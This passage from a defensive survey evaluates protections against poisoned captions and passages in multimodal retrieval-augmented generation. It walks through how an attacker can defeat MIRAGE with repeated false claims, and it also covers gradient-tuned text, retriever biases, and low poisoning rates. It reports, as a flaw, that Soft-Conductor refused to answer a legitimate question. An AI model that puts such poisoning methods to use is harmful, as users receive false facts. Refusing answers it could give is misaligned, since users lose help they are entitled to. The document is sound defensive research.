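For plain false captions, these results are more encouraging than any obtained with similarity scores. But the questions came from WebQA, and subjects such as birds and landmarks are well documented online. If a small shop's own listing is the only page that mentions a red chair, a search finds either nothing or the poisoned listing, which seems to confirm the claim.

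### Agreement among retrieved documents

A system that retrieves several entries can compare them with one another. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built such a defence for text-only systems:

1. Split the retrieved passages into sentences and treat each sentence as a claim.
2. Pair up claims from different passages that share enough words. A language-inference model estimates whether each pair agrees or conflicts.
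3. Search for counter-evidence to the highest-ranked claims.
4. Score each claim as log(1 + n) + α · (trust in the website) + β · (retrieval score), where n is the number of claims that support it.
5. Drop claims one at a time as long as this raises the total, which is the sum of the claim scores plus the weights of all agreements minus the weights of all conflicts.
6. If too many conflicts remain, or the surviving claims come from too few websites, ignore the retrieved text and let the model answer from its own knowledge. Otherwise, give the model only the surviving claims.

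The table shows GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy out of 100. Without retrieval, the model scored 75.9. The last column gives the share of questions for which MIRAGE used any of the retrieved text.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary retrieval | MIRAGE | Retrieved text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half false | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All false | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

The defence relies on true claims recurring across sources and false ones conflicting. That held in this experiment partly because a model rewrote each passage separately and so introduced different errors. An attacker can repeat the same error. For example, the system could retrieve one true claim and four copies of a false one, each from a different website. If we leave out the terms for trust and retrieval score, and give every agreement and conflict a weight of 0.9, each false claim has three supporters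 and scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39, while the true claim scores 0. With all five claims, the total is 5.5 for support plus 5.4 for agreements minus 3.6 for conflicts, or 7.3. Dropping the true claim removes all four conflicts and raises the total to 10.9, so MIRAGE would discard it and pass the false claim to the model.

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy. Zou and colleagues mounted such an attack in PoisonedRAG by planting five false texts per question. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that spreads one false claim over several documents, each of which looks harmless alone.

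Requiring a minimum number of websites makes such an attack harder. When all passages were false, removing this requirement lowered MIRAGE's score by 26.5%, more than removing any other single part. A shop's own knowledge base comes from only one website, so the operator would have to count contributors instead, but one person can open several accounts.

Comparing captions also requires another caption that addresses the same claim. In the example from Edemacu and Shokri, no other caption in the store mentions P. Susheela's earrings, so nothing contradicts the false claim about them. Even when two captions conflict, the conflict alone doesn't show which one is false. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines contradiction checks with four other signals, and limits how these checks count so that one poisoned document can't make its clean neighbours look suspicious.

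Retrieving more entries can dilute a false one. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) retrieve more texts than the model needs, then discard those with oddly unpredictable wording and those unusually similar to the question. The similarity filter targets something a planted text needs in order to rank high. However, Cheng and colleagues set its threshold from a random sample of the store. Most entries in a large store are unrelated to a given question, so a useful true entry could easily exceed the threshold too. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, true captions also ranked first more often than MM-MEPA's false ones, so the false captions were probably not conspicuously close to the question.

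Diluting a poisoned image with other retrieved images has had modest results. When Liang and colleagues gave the generator the top three images instead of only the poisoned one, the share of responses that gave the attacker's answer fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The two extra images came from a general photo collection and were probably irrelevant to most of the questions.

*RAGuard* (2026) measures influence instead of agreement. It generates an answer without each retrieved document in turn and discards documents whose removal changes the answer unusually much. A false caption must influence the answer to succeed, but the method could also discard a true caption if it is the only one that contains the answer. With five retrieved documents, the method also needs five extra generator runs per question.

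### Disagreement among retrievers

An entry that ranks high with one retriever and low with another may have been tuned to the first. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) combined embedding search with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question. In the paper's tests, this combination blocked every attack that used the embedding model's gradients to choose words. Such an attack can move a text's embedding close to the question's without using the words that BM25 counts.

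A second image encoder should also catch many of Ju and colleagues' altered images, because they rarely reached the top results of a retriever they were not tuned for.

An attacker can raise the rank of a false caption in almost any retriever by writing it in ordinary language that echoes the question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that text built around the query accounted for most of the damage to BM25's rankings. With BGE-small, a small embedding model, poisoned text based on the query alone reached the results for every target in both datasets. Additional text could also shift the rankings of a hybrid retriever.

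Edemacu and Shokri's WebQA results support the same conclusion. CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP each retrieved the false caption for about nine in ten questions, so all three must have retrieved it for at least 70% of questions, even if no two missed it on the same question. Flagging disagreement among these retrievers would therefore have failed to catch the false caption for most questions.

Retrievers may also agree because they share a bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers favor short documents, literal matches and information near the beginning of a document. In one test, the retrievers ranked a poisoned document that exploited these biases above the one with the real evidence 100% of the time. Given the poisoned documents, GPT-4o models answered less accurately than with no document.

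### Comparing an entry with the rest of the store

Some filters look for patterns across a whole collection. TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, does this for training data. Besides comparing each caption with the captions of similar images, it measures five other things:

- whether images with similar captions resemble the entry's own image
- whether moving from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same entries as moving in the opposite order
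- how much similarity drops when the comparison switches from one modality to the other
- how often a phrase from the entry's text recurs in the collection
- whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit its image's neighbours better

An example for the last measure is a dog photograph captioned "a dog on a beach, cheap car insurance". Deleting the last three words would bring the caption closer to the captions of other dog photographs.

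No single measure detects every attack, so TraceGuard combines measures into five rankings and looks for entries near the top of several. It then searches for uncommon phrases that these entries share, which can turn up related entries that ranked lower. Finally, it chooses how much to remove without knowing how much of the collection is poisoned.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. Of the competing filters, VDC, which uses a vision-language model to find mismatches, removed the most poisoned pairs, averaging 46.9% of them and 23.0% of clean pairs. But an attack can still succeed with the few poisoned pairs that TraceGuard misses. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned pairs from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after training, compared with 93.1% without the filter.

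TraceGuard looks for traces that many poisoned examples share, which makes it poorly suited to retrieval. MM-MEPA's captions each concern a different question and a different wrong answer, so they need not share any phrase. Low poisoning rates are a problem even in the setting TraceGuard was designed for, where it missed the BadCLIP++ attack at all four tested rates below 5%. A retrieval store of 100,000 entries with 230 false captions would have a poisoning rate of only 0.23%.

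Comparing an entry with its neighbours doesn't require the poison to be repeated, so that part of the check could work in a retrieval store. It should catch a caption on the wrong subject, but a caption that gives the wrong colour for a chair will still resemble other chair captions. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also tests its clustering filter on the report text and finds that the attack's retrieval success is largely unchanged.

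A more promising version would use embeddings only to find entries about the same product, then have a language model compare their claims. If three listings for the Alder armchair all give its colours as green, grey and blue, and a fourth adds red, the fourth should be checked. TraceGuard's search for recurring phrases could also help against bulk attacks, such as one advertisement pasted under hundreds of pictures. There is no evidence yet that either idea works on poisoned retrieval stores.

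### Edit history and signatures

Controls on who can write to the store don't require judging the caption's content. Promptfoo, an AI security testing company, recommends authorization, review and a permanent audit trail for every image-text pair in a medical knowledge base. It also suggests planting artificial falsehoods in an isolated copy of the system to test whether the defences work.

A digital signature can protect an entry from undetected changes after its author submits it. The author's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image and caption together, and signs it with a private key. Before using the entry, the system checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone without the private key changes even one word, the check fails. The signature has to cover both the image and the caption, because a signature on the image alone would remain valid if someone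 replaced the caption with a false one.

This would stop one form of the attack by Edemacu and Shokri, in which an outsider edits the captions of existing entries. It would not stop the other form, in which the attacker adds new entries, if the attacker has permission to do so. A dishonest seller can sign a false listing, but the signature would still identify the seller's account, so after finding one false caption the operator could review or remove everything else from that account. Edemacu and Shokri did not test edit controls, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

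An edit history also makes review easier. If someone changes "green, grey and blue" to "green, grey, blue and red", a reviewer has to check only one new claim. The system can keep using the old caption until the reviewer approves the change. Reviewers still need a reliable source. In the M3Att study, medical students looking for reworded reports found few of them from the text alone.

An operator can go further and accept no captions from outsiders. Attackers then cannot submit false captions, but Ju and colleagues still succeeded with altered pictures against a store that wrote its own captions.

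### Falling back on the model's own knowledge

If the retrieved evidence looks unreliable, the system can ignore it and let the model answer unaided. In *CoRe-MMRAG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers without retrieval. It then picks the most relevant entry by considering images and texts together, answers again from that entry, compares the two answers and chooses one. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly dated an aircraft's first flight to December 20, 1957 without retrieval, but noisy retrieved text led it to answer August 29, 1970.

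With additional training, this method improved results by 5.6% on InfoSeek and 9.3% on Encyclopedic-VQA, another benchmark of knowledge questions about images. Tian and colleagues designed it for noisy or inconsistent evidence and did not test it on planted falsehoods. Using image and text together to pick an entry helps when the two match different entries, but a false caption that matches both the question and its photograph creates no such disagreement.

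Getting the model's own answer in a separate step matters because false evidence may change an answer the model would otherwise get right. Liang and colleagues tested six models on questions the models could answer correctly without retrieval. When given a poisoned image, the models switched to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average.

In the same experiment, the models answered 49.3% of all questions correctly without retrieval and 83.6% with a clean image. On the harder half, the figures were 20.6% and 73.7%. A system that fell back on the model's own knowledge too readily would therefore lose much of the benefit of its knowledge base. The model's own knowledge can't replace facts that exist only in that knowledge base, such as a shop's current stock.

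### QIMG-7

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, July 2026) introduced QIMG-7, the benchmark that provides the best evidence on when to trust which source. Its 110 questions, such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?", come from four datasets. The model receives five text passages and one image with its title, caption and source page. Because the benchmark supplies this evidence directly, it tests the effect of false evidence after retrieval, not how easily that evidence is retrieved.

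Each question appears in 16 conditions. The passages are either all true or all false, and the image evidence is either clean or polluted in one of seven ways:

| Pollution | What changes |
|---|---|
| Caption flip | The caption becomes false, but the image stays the same |
| Entity swap | An image from another question replaces the original |
| Semantic entity rewrite | An AI editor changes something that the image shows |
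| Typography | A false claim appears as writing inside the image |
| Adversarial patch | A small patch pulls the image's embedding towards a false concept |
| Image blend | Elements of another image appear in the picture |
| Style transfer | The picture takes on the style of another image |

A language model made the false passages by rewriting each true one, with instructions to change at least two facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and graded them against the true evidence. A supported answer earned 1 point, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncertain one 0.25 and an unsupported one 0. One of the researchers also graded 96 answers by hand, and those labels matched the model's on 78.

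The study compares several ways of producing the final answer, including four that don't inspect the image itself. Answer-Consensus takes three answers, one from the model's own knowledge, one from text and one from text and image, and picks the one most similar to the others. TextTrust judges whether the five passages look trustworthy, then uses the text-only answer if they do and the model's own knowledge if they don't. The Cascaded Router makes two similar judgements in a row and also considers the image's caption. Field-Selector examines the passages, the caption and all three answers before choosing one.

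| Method | True text | False text | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| Cascaded Router | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

False text cut the score of the ordinary system, which uses text and image, from 0.908 to 0.490, far below the model's score with no evidence. Answer-Consensus didn't help, presumably because two of its three answers relied on the same false passages.

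Field-Selector had the highest balanced score, but its 1.5-point lead over TextTrust could be due to the choice of questions (95% confidence interval: −0.6 to 3.6 points). Its lead was clearer when the text was true, at 4.5 points. TextTrust costs about a fifth as much to run, at an estimated $0.23 per 1,000 questions compared with $1.14.

Both methods succeed mainly by recognising bad text. Field-Selector relied on the model's own knowledge in 98.9% of cases with false text. When the text was true, it usually chose the text-only answer, and it chose the answer based on both text and image in only 6.0% of cases. TextTrust rejected the false passages every time. Its task may have been easier than in practice, because the language model altered the five passages separately, so they probably contradicted one another. Passages that all repeated the same falsehood would be harder to reject.

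Whether routing helps also depends on the judging model. Field-Selector raised the balanced score with GPT-4.1-mini from 0.692 to 0.785. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it more than doubled the score on false text, from 0.287 to 0.607, but lowered the score on true text from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the score on false text fell from 0.376 to 0.255, and the balanced score barely changed, from 0.505 to 0.501. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may judge evidence better.

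### A false caption beside sound text

Polluted image evidence did little damage when the passages were true. The ordinary system scored 0.904 with a clean image and averaged 0.908 across the seven kinds of pollution. For the ordinary system and the three routers that consider captions, the average changed by at most 2.6 points. A single false caption therefore seems to do little harm when several true passages already answer the question.

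This average covers seven kinds of pollution, only one of which is a false caption on an unchanged image, so a large effect of false captions could be hidden in it. Eletter and colleagues break down the results by kind of pollution only for the conditions with false text. In those conditions, a false caption lowered the ordinary system's score from 0.479 to 0.466, a small loss compared with the one the false text had already caused.

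The questions also favour text, since most can be answered without a picture, and the prompt tells the model to prefer information that is consistent across sources. A false caption in MM-MEPA has much more influence because it may be the only text about the relevant detail. Even with one true entry beside it, the false caption often misled BLIP-2 on WebQA. In a store where captions are the main source of facts, a false caption acts more like QIMG-7's false text than like its polluted images.

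Reliable text also has to address the question. For a question about the life of William Post, the passages were unaltered but mostly irrelevant, and the image carried a false line of text saying that Post invented the microwave oven. The ordinary system repeated the claim. Field-Selector rejected it and answered from the model's own knowledge, but that answer also got biographical details wrong. The grading model did not detect the errors and gave the answer full marks.

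A defence can make a harmless false caption harmful. In one example, the question was about Ernst & Young's Global Review, and the image had a false caption about an audit report from PwC, a rival firm. The ordinary system ignored the caption and gave a good summary based on the passages. Soft-Conductor, a variant of Field-Selector that can also write a new answer, classified the image as irrelevant and the text as not specific enough. It discarded both and replied that it could not provide the information. An attacker might therefore be able to block correct answers even without getting false ones accepted.

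Attack success rates do not count the correct answers a system loses when a defence is added. Dahal and Xiong counted these losses for text-only defences, using 87 HotpotQA questions that the system had answered correctly without a defence. With TrustRAG, 20 answers were still clearly correct, 5 were clearly lost, and 62 were too uncertain to count either way.
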